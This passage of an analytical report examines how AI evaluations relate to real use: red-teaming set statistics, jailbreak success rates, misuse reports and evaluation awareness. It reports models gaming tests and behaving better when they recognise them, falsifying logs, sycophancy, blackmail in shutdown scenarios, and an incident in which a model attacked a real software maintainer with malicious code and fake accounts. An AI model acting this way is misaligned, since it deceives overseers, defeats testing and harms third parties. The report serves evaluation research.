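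A trial may also end too soon to show what people have learned. Mondal and Bhardwaj point out that students who finish exercises faster with AI often do not remember more later or solve new problems better. To measure this, researchers have to test the students again without the AI.

These difficulties are smaller for a product with one purpose. The maker of the hiring tool could ask recruiters to shortlist old applications, some with the tool's ranking and some without, and see whether they read past the first few names. The developer of a general-purpose model would need a separate trial for each important use.

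### Simulated users

If a language model could play the user convincingly, developers could run thousands of conversations overnight. Bean and colleagues tested whether one could by repeating their trial with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They instructed the model to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and invent no symptoms.

The simulated patients did much better than the real ones, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and choosing the right care in 57.3%. Their choices were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did, while real people given the same scenario and chatbot made different choices from one another.

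The simulation also did not show which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another for choosing care, real people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the simulated and real scores were unrelated. A developer who relied on the simulation would have been too optimistic and tried to fix the wrong scenarios.

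This is one experiment with a single prompt and an old model, so it does not rule out better simulations. OpenAI's attempts to simulate several turns of ChatGPT conversations did not noticeably improve its forecasts either, but it was forecasting the model's misbehaviour, not what users achieved. Mondal and Bhardwaj still propose simulators tailored to particular users, goals and settings as one way to make evaluation affordable.

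Developers could check a simulator against a trial before relying on it. They would adjust it on half the trial's scenarios until it reproduced both the average and the range of human results, then test whether it predicted the results on the other half. A simulator that passed could help test small updates to the same chatbot. It would be less reliable for a very different model, because people may change how they ask questions once they see what the new model can do.

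## What red-teaming sets can show about rare harms and real attackers

Volunteers in a trial usually want the right answer, so they reveal little about people who want help with something a model should refuse. Developers use red-teaming sets to test how a model responds to such people. The prompts in these sets are deliberately unlike ordinary use, and they have to represent attackers with different goals, skills, tools and persistence.

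In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined two widely used sets, AdvBench (520 requests) and HarmBench (400 requests). They expect real attackers to hide their purpose, word their requests carefully and write prompts unlike everyday ones. But many requests in the two sets make their purpose obvious, and phrases such as "without getting caught" recur. Models that refused nearly all the original requests complied with most of them after rewording.

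Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, a data-labelling company that may benefit from doubts about free datasets. Their description of attackers also comes from earlier writing on security, not from a sample of real attacks. Some attackers surely write requests as blunt as those in AdvBench, but a set of blunt requests can't show how a model responds to less blunt ones.

### What a clean result proves

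Suppose a model refuses all 520 requests in AdvBench. If each request independently has the same chance p of producing a harmful reply, the chance of seeing no harmful replies is (1 − p)^520, which falls to 5% when p is 0.57%. The 520 refusals therefore give 95% confidence that the failure rate on prompts of this kind is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. The "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand described in 1983, gives almost the same answer by setting the upper limit at about 3/n after n tries without a failure.

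This is a weak guarantee against a serious harm, because a model at the limit would give 5,700 harmful replies to a million such requests. Kaur, of the security company APIsec's research laboratory, calculates how often a model with a given failure rate would pass. The table shows the chance of a clean result for three test sizes, and the number of prompts needed to bring this chance below 5%.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | Prompts needed |
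|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests would pass a test of that size four times out of five.

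By Kaur's calculations, public red-teaming sets are large enough to test for common harms but far too small to test for rare ones. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model fails on 1% of requests or 0.5%. A test of 520 prompts with no failures is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which is strong evidence for that rate. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. Kaur had to assume these failure rates because developers publish few estimates.

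A single reproducible harmful reply proves that a model can produce one, but a model may still be able to produce one however many times it has refused.

### Near-duplicates and long attacks

The calculation treats the 520 AdvBench prompts as separate pieces of evidence, but Golchin and Wetter found that over 45% were near-identical to another prompt (a similarity score of at least 0.95) and over 11% were almost exact copies. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

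A model that refuses one request will probably refuse a near copy, so the second refusal adds little evidence. Kaur's correction for prompts that share a template counts 520 prompts, in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, as about 150 independent ones. This raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Counting only the unique 11% of AdvBench would raise it to about 5%.

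The 5% figure is probably too pessimistic, because models can respond very differently to similar requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each. The chance of a harmful reply sometimes changed by a factor of more than a thousand, although the meaning stayed roughly the same. Near copies therefore add some information, but to find out how much, an evaluator has to measure how closely the results agree within each group of near copies.

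Kaur warns of a similar counting mistake with human red-teamers. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has made one attempt. Someone has to start over to make a second independent attempt.

One attempt can still provide a lot of evidence. Suppose a team of testers would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. The team is then nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against a dangerous one. A fixed test set would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence when testing for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against an acceptable one. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations. Developers can measure the team's success rate against dangerous models by having it attack a model that definitely has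 the dangerous ability, but almost none report the result.

### Distance from ordinary chat

Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 user messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a scale where identical texts score 1, prompts in the red-teaming sets had a similarity of about 0.18 to one another and 0.06 to the ordinary messages. The results were nearly the same whether Kaur compared words or used a neural network to compare meanings. Some of the gap was inevitable, because the sets concentrate on crime and other harms, while ordinary chat covers a wide range of topics, including recipes and homework.

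By two other measures, the two red-teaming sets differed from each other about as much as they differed from ordinary chat. If they had been similar, that would have been some evidence, though not proof, that both were close to real attacks.

Kaur stresses that none of these figures measures how much the sets differ from real attacks. A set can differ from ordinary chat because it closely resembles what attackers send, as its designers intend. To check that resemblance, researchers would need a large public collection of real attack messages, and Kaur knows of none. Kaur considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing sets. An independent body might have to control access to it, since people could also use it to learn how to attack models.

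### When attack success rates can be compared

The attack success rate is the share of red-teaming attempts that succeed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for comparing these rates between models or attack methods. The rates have to refer to the same thing (conceptual coherence), and each has to measure it accurately (measurement validity).

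Attack success rates often measure different things because studies allow attackers different numbers of tries. In one study, researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their new attack and 31% for an older one. But they collected 392 replies to each request with the new attack and used software to pick the most promising, while they collected only one reply with the older attack. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful reply on each try, it has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 tries.

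Trying a harmful request once is a reasonable model of a curious user who gives up after a refusal, but many tries better represent a persistent attacker and can produce very different results. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several small open models. On a single try, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 tries at each request, Llama had given at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%.

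An automated judge assessed those replies, so some of them may have been harmless. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 reply in 10,000 would raise at least one false alarm for 63% of the requests. This judge was probably more reliable than that, since it flagged replies from another model, Olmo 3 7B, for only 17.9% of the requests.

The requests themselves can also make a rate inaccurate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts from a study of whether models would break AI companies' usage policies. Some were innocent, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts on political activities, only one asked for something that would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless, so a model would have been scored as unsafe for answering harmless requests.

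As in the comparisons between languages, the judge's own errors can also distort the rate:

measured rate = share of harmful replies caught × true rate + share of harmless replies wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both give harmful replies 50% of the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more harm in the first system and raises more false alarms about the second. When harms are rare, false alarms can make up most of the measured rate. If the true rate is 0.1%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful replies but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the measured rate is about 1.1%, or 11 times the true rate.

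Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 replies, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. Attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge rated Llama 2 more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%), although this difference could be due to chance. Another rated Llama 3 more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%), largely because it counted refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons as successful attacks. The first author's labels showed little difference between the models, with rates of 4.2% and 5.0%.

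Some judges also disagreed about what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates, which two judges flagged as violent and two others treated as parody. Researchers don't always settle such questions in advance. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harmfulness and five developed their own.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

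A harmful output may have a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers too low to estimate by plain sampling. Angell and colleagues estimate small probabilities by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They weight each harmful reply by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's probability. Suppose 100 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimate for the original model is then 100/500 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method needed a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as plain sampling, but it requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators rarely have for leading models.

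That procedure gives the risk from one request, but a developer also needs to know the risk from untested requests. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to accurately predict the worst risks among the other 70%. But both groups contained rewordings of the same 309 requests, so the test shows that the method works for new wording but not whether it works for new goals.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the worst result among far more queries than they had tested. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic. They estimated each test query's chance of producing a harmful output, then extrapolated from the ten most dangerous. This relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict record floods. If Q(n) is the chance of harm that only one query in n exceeds, then for large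 n:

−log(−log Q(n)) ≈ a + b log n

where a and b are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten queries. For example, suppose that 1 query in 100 has a chance above 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has a chance above 1 in 10,000. The formula then predicts that 1 query in 100,000 has a chance above 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have missed that query.

When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. In most of the experiments, the researchers forecast the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because calculating that took much less computation than sampling and judging many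 replies.

The forecasts assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and that attackers do not adapt. These assumptions are reasonable for ordinary users over a short period, but poor for an attacker who studies each refusal and tries something else.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often rare behavior occurs without using the model's weights. Their method breaks a rare event into stages. If each stage keeps the most extreme tenth of the results and then looks for more prompts like the ones that produced them, three stages reach an event with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 runs, they estimated how often models produce extremely long replies. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models.

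Their prompts came from a random process based on another model's vocabulary, so they present the probabilities as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. They explain that automated red-teaming cannot provide such probabilities because the software keeps moving towards prompts that work. Its success rate therefore depends on both how common the failures are and how well the software searches.

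### Reports of real misuse

AI companies get some evidence of what real attackers do by investigating accounts that break their rules. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these accounts, 80% misused the programming agent Claude Code, and the median account used Claude for 16 attack techniques. A red-teaming set of single prompts with single replies cannot represent this kind of activity.

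The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain some of the increase. An attacker's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score (a correlation of 0.28), so red-teamers who imitate only experts could miss many dangerous users. Anthropic analysed only accounts with enough detail to classify, so long sessions with an agent may be over-represented because they leave more evidence.

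Attackers also vary widely. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 that involve suspected state-sponsored groups, commercial spyware vendors and lone individuals. Their aims include fraud, surveillance and biological misuse, and the more sophisticated attackers continually test Anthropic's safeguards. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use more than one AI model. A test of a single model could therefore miss a harm that is only visible when someone looks at all of these tools together.

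These reports do not show how common each kind of misuse is. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse", because it chose the most notable and novel ones. It banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026), but that total covers violations of several policies, including the one on supported countries. Bengio and colleagues find that criminal use of AI-generated content is well documented, but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity are limited.

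Companies' misuse reports can still help find gaps in a red-teaming set. If most of the cyber attackers a company investigates use agents, a set of chat prompts needs agent tasks as well. The reports can't show how much weight to give each kind of attack, because they leave out misuse that nobody detected. A company's detection software may also miss the same attacks as its red-teaming set, especially if both rely on the same ideas about what an attack looks like.

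A company could run a better check with its private records. It could take requests from newly banned accounts, see which kinds got past its safeguards, and compare the results with predictions from its red-teaming set. An independent evaluator could repeat the comparison. The company would need new cases each time because past failures can be a poor guide to the next model. OpenAI, for example, predicted changes in misbehaviour less accurately from challenging prompts than from replayed conversations.

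### Whether a threat model must replace the intended purpose

Article 10 of the EU AI Act ties test data to a system's intended purpose, but no honest provider intends its system to help criminals. Security specialists work from a threat model instead, which describes who might attack a system and how. Chouldechova and colleagues propose a version for red-teaming with three parts:

- criteria for which replies count as harmful
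- a distribution of goals, meaning how often attackers want each kind of harm
- the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information.

Suppose an applicant tries to cheat the hiring tool. The attack succeeds if the tool ranks the applicant higher for reasons unrelated to the job. Almost all such applicants want an interview, so the distribution of goals is simple. The applicant can edit the CV freely but never sees the tool's scores, and can send only a few applications to each employer. A test that allowed 10,000 tries with the scores visible would exaggerate the risk from this applicant. It might realistically represent attacks by a company that had bought its own copy of the tool and sold advice on how to beat it.

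The four aspects of a setting can serve as a checklist for the attack conditions in a threat model. Geography affects the languages attackers use, behaviour includes their persistence, function covers their tools, and context includes whether anyone is likely to notice the attack. But the aspects leave out what attackers want and what counts as success, and without these an evaluator can't decide which prompts belong in the set. For misuse, evaluators therefore have to replace the intended purpose with a threat model.

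The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list every legitimate use, but it can describe a particular attacker, such as a beginner with a laptop and a free week, and test how far that person would get. The result applies only to attackers of that kind. To estimate a success rate for all attackers, the developer would need the distribution of their goals, which is unknown and may change once a more capable model comes out.

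The developer also writes the threat model, just as a provider writes the statement of purpose, and could make the test easy by assuming an attacker who gives up after one refusal. For systemic risks, the Code of Practice limits this freedom by requiring testing to match the skill of likely misusers. If developers published their threat models, outsiders could compare the assumed attackers with those in the misuse reports.

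## Whether models behave differently when they recognise a test

A red-teaming set that matches real attackers' goals, languages and tools could still give misleading results if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. This recognition is called evaluation awareness.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies every test case and 5% of deployment cases as tests, its failure rate will be zero in testing and 9.5% in deployment. Reweighting the test cases can't correct this, because the model classified none of them as real.

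### Recognition in GPT-5.2

Evaluators can measure whether a model classifies a transcript as a test when asked, whether it mentions a test unprompted, and whether recognising a test changes its behaviour. A high result on one measure does not guarantee a high result on the others.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the OpenAI study that forecast misbehaviour from replayed conversations, also measured whether GPT-5.2 recognised tests. The researchers showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also had GPT-5.2 search the reasoning written before each answer for statements that the conversation was an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. In a further search, they looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the work.

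| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covert misbehaviour) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the scoring) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (software bugs) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
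| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |
| AIME (contest mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |

The classifier relied largely on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. Test builders can easily change a file name, but they would find it harder to make a contest problem look like an everyday request.

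These near-perfect rates show that the transcripts contain recognisable features, but not that GPT-5.2 noticed them while it was working, because the classifier saw the finished transcript and the question itself raised the possibility of a test.

Unprompted mentions were much rarer, and their rate varied widely between datasets. The 26.8% rate for scheming comes almost entirely from one large dataset about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where the rate was 43.7%. Across the other 14 scheming datasets it was about 2%, and in eight of them it was zero, although the classifier labelled nearly all of their transcripts as tests.

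The similar rates for real and replayed conversations support using replays for forecasting. But the replayed conversations were GPT-5.2's own, so the comparison does not show whether a new model would notice that an older model had written the earlier replies.

The researchers also had a model judge how far metagaming had influenced each decision, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 in the scheming tests, 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in real conversations. These scores are judgements about GPT-5.2's written reasoning, so they can't show what it would have done without metagaming.

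### Recognition that a model does not mention

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed o3 through a part of its training that was meant to improve its abilities and included no alignment tasks. During this training, the share of alignment-test samples in which o3 mentioned such tests rose from 2% to 20.6%.

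Later training reduced metagaming much more in one scenario than in another. In the first, the model can falsify a log to hide readings above a limit. Between the end of the abilities training and release, metagaming in this scenario fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to write down its thoughts about the test. In the second scenario, which has an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

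Training a model to stop mentioning tests could make the problem worse, because the model might still recognise them silently. Researchers can study silent recognition by training a model to behave in a visibly different way during tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers trained a model to add type hints, optional labels in Python code, in tests but not in deployment. If the model writes type hints without mentioning a test in its reasoning, the hints indicate that it has recognised one. Ordinary models have no such marker, so results from this model may not apply to them.

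Some second-hand evidence suggests that Claude Mythos Preview, a leading model, sometimes recognises tests without saying so. Failure First, a website that summarised Anthropic's system card (safety report) for the model, lists a rate of about 29%.

### Experiments that change what a model believes

To find out whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change that recognition while keeping the task the same. Anthropic did this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing features, which are patterns of internal activity associated with particular concepts. It chose features that had become much more prominent during alignment training. Hobbhahn (2025) said in a talk on the results, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, that many of them were associated with fakery or tests. According to Hobbhahn, when Anthropic suppressed the feature for "fake or suspicious content",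 the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more.

This suggests that the model behaved well in the tests partly because it recognised them. However, a feature for suspicious content might also help a model detect fraudulent requests. If so, suppressing it would increase misbehaviour for a reason unrelated to test recognition.

When researchers edited models' written reasoning, removing thoughts about evaluation increased covert harmful behaviour and adding them reduced it, according to Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a 2025 study by Abdelnabi and Salem in which changing models' awareness of tests shifted safety-related behaviour by different amounts and in different directions, depending on the model.

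A simpler experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that offered a chance to cheat, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a flawed coding task that was not designed as a trap, even though it had cheated very little on most of peralice's traps. The work took a couple of days and the main comparison used a single environment, so peralice calls it very tentative.

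OpenAI's results were different. Hsu and Arnesen found that six models made worse safety decisions in tests than in comparable real situations. They also varied what they told an agent about the test. Telling it that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but its score rose substantially when it was told the test's correct purpose and fell substantially when it was told an incorrect one. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning.

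The effects may differ because models guess differently about what a test is for. An agent that thinks a safety test measures persistence may continue despite a warning that it would obey in ordinary work. Schoen and Nitishinskaya similarly describe how a model could recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it should follow every instruction. The line that peralice added may have worked partly as a hint, because it mentioned behaviour, which is close to the test's true purpose.

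Recognising a test can therefore make a model's score too high or too low. A developer who knows only that a model recognised the test cannot tell whether to adjust the score up or down.

### Telling a model that its target was real

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied a case in which a model treated real people as part of a test. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI says in *Investigating alignment failures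 in AISI's incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted.

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If that mistake caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the code. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary to state or suggest that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another system imitated the internet. They also asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

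With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Even with all 16, it attacked in every sample. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples.

Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. This result depends partly on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three of the six models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

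The replay was itself a simulation, which is a weakness of the experiment that is hard to avoid. Mythos 5 could have accepted the added facts when questioned but still treated the task as an exercise while working on it. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

The models' reasoning also suggests that a stated belief does not always cause the action. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any reasoning about real-world harm. Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, even though human programmers also use these assistants. Every clearly invalid reason that the researchers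 identified supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task.

Evaluators sometimes discount a model's misbehaviour because the model said the situation was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend still treating such misbehaviour as important evidence, and the July incident is a good reason to agree.

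### More recognition in newer models

Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, and Opus 5.5 did not attack at all. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because Opus 5.5 more often reasoned that it might be in an alignment test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from recognising the test.

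The same doubt applies to tests that find nothing wrong. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts by Claude Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7 to sabotage safety research, but could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they recognised the evaluation.

Such doubts are hard to settle. Evaluators would like to compare runs in which a model suspects it is being tested with runs in which it does not, but if it is suspicious in almost every run, too few of the others remain. They also need the model's written reasoning to reveal its suspicions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour, partly by reading this reasoning, are weakening.

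Even if a model often suspects that it is being tested, its behaviour in the test might still be a fair guide to real use, provided it is just as suspicious there. Evaluators therefore also need to know how often the model suspects a test in deployment, which outsiders usually can't find out.

Chinese models, like American ones, can recognise when they are being tested. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. Constantin (2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among these models in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

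### Training on cases like the test

A test can also stop predicting behaviour in use because the developer has trained the model on similar cases. Even a model that doesn't recognise the test may have learned the right response to that kind of scenario without learning to behave well elsewhere.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using tests that put a model in a fictional dilemma, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that avoided the unethical option. With about 10,000 examples, the misbehaviour rate on the tests fell from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

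Training on the test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, although anyone who saw only this score would conclude that the model had become about 20 times safer. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it in general.

The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. These conversations were much less like the tests, in which the model faces the dilemma itself and has to act. This training improved the test score as much as the largest set of test-like scenarios did, using one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better in the separate audits.

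Anthropic trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. These models differed in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

### Whether a rule about data could catch either problem

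An inspector who applied Article 10 of the EU AI Act could catch crude signs of a test. If the maker of the hiring tool tested it with CVs from "Test Applicant 1" and "Test Applicant 2", the inspector could object that real CVs look different. Subtler signs would be harder to find. A common way to test for discrimination is to submit two CVs that are identical except for the name. Each CV could be realistic, but a model that saw both might recognise the test and rank them more evenly than it would rank real applicants.

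Whether a model recognises a test also depends on the model. The next model could readily recognise the same CVs as a test even if this year's model does not. A regulator could instead require that the tested model classify test cases as tests no more often than real ones. GPT-5.2 came close to meeting this standard with replayed conversations. The developer would need a sample of real use and would have to repeat the check for every model. Equal rates would not prove that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use, and few records of real use exist for rare dangers such as weapons development.

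To find out whether a model was trained on cases similar to the test, an inspector has to compare the test with the training data. This should find copied or paraphrased questions, but it might miss scenarios like Anthropic's, which were newly written and shared only the test's structure.

Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train a model directly on cases that resemble the test when the fault is narrow, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak. To tell whether such training has fixed a broader fault, evaluators have to observe the model in situations unlike those in the training.

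A requirement on data alone could therefore catch careless versions of both problems but not the serious ones. The external validity requirement in the EU's Code of Practice comes closer to catching those. To meet it, a developer could compare a model's decisions in tests with its decisions in similar real situations, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI has started to track the difference, but a developer can measure it directly only for models already in use.

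## Failures that appeared only after release

Some gaps between testing and use are discovered only after people have started using a model. In the best-documented cases, the developers published both what they had tested and what went wrong. Checking these cases against the four aspects of a setting (geography, context, behaviour and function) can show whether an evaluator who had considered each aspect before release would have found the gap.

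### A flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI calls this behaviour sycophancy. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the update got through testing.

OpenAI had run evaluation datasets on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and it treats the results as a proxy for usefulness. Its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users but also covered topics such as suicide. Expert testers on its staff had spent time talking to the model. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of people using the old version.

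The update generally scored well on the datasets, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for some time, but none of the tests the company used to decide on releases measured it. The company relied on the users' ratings over the testers' impressions.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

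The A/B test was probably OpenAI's most representative test. The participants were real users asking their own questions, so the test distribution was close to the deployment distribution without reweighting. But the test measured the wrong outcome, because people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, which it thinks made the model more agreeable. Users' approval then counted in the update's favour in the A/B test. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

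The checklist would have helped only partly. Under "context", an evaluator could have written that people ask ChatGPT for personal advice, where flattery can do harm. But OpenAI says it had seen less of this use a year earlier and had not made it a primary focus, so the evaluator might have left it out. Even a large set of personal conversations would have revealed the problem only if someone scored the replies for flattery. That choice is obvious only in hindsight, because an evaluator in early 2025 could have listed dozens of other faults to score. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so checking that every rule had a test would have been more likely to find the gap.

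### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its safety rules. OpenAI says it learned this over time, but does not say how often it happens. According to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), Anthropic has also reported difficulty keeping a model safe throughout a conversation.

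Developers' test results can look much better than this. OpenAI reported that in its tests, GPT-5 followed the company's rules on delusions, psychosis and mania 93% of the time, up from 27%. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, object that the users in those test conversations state their distress clearly.

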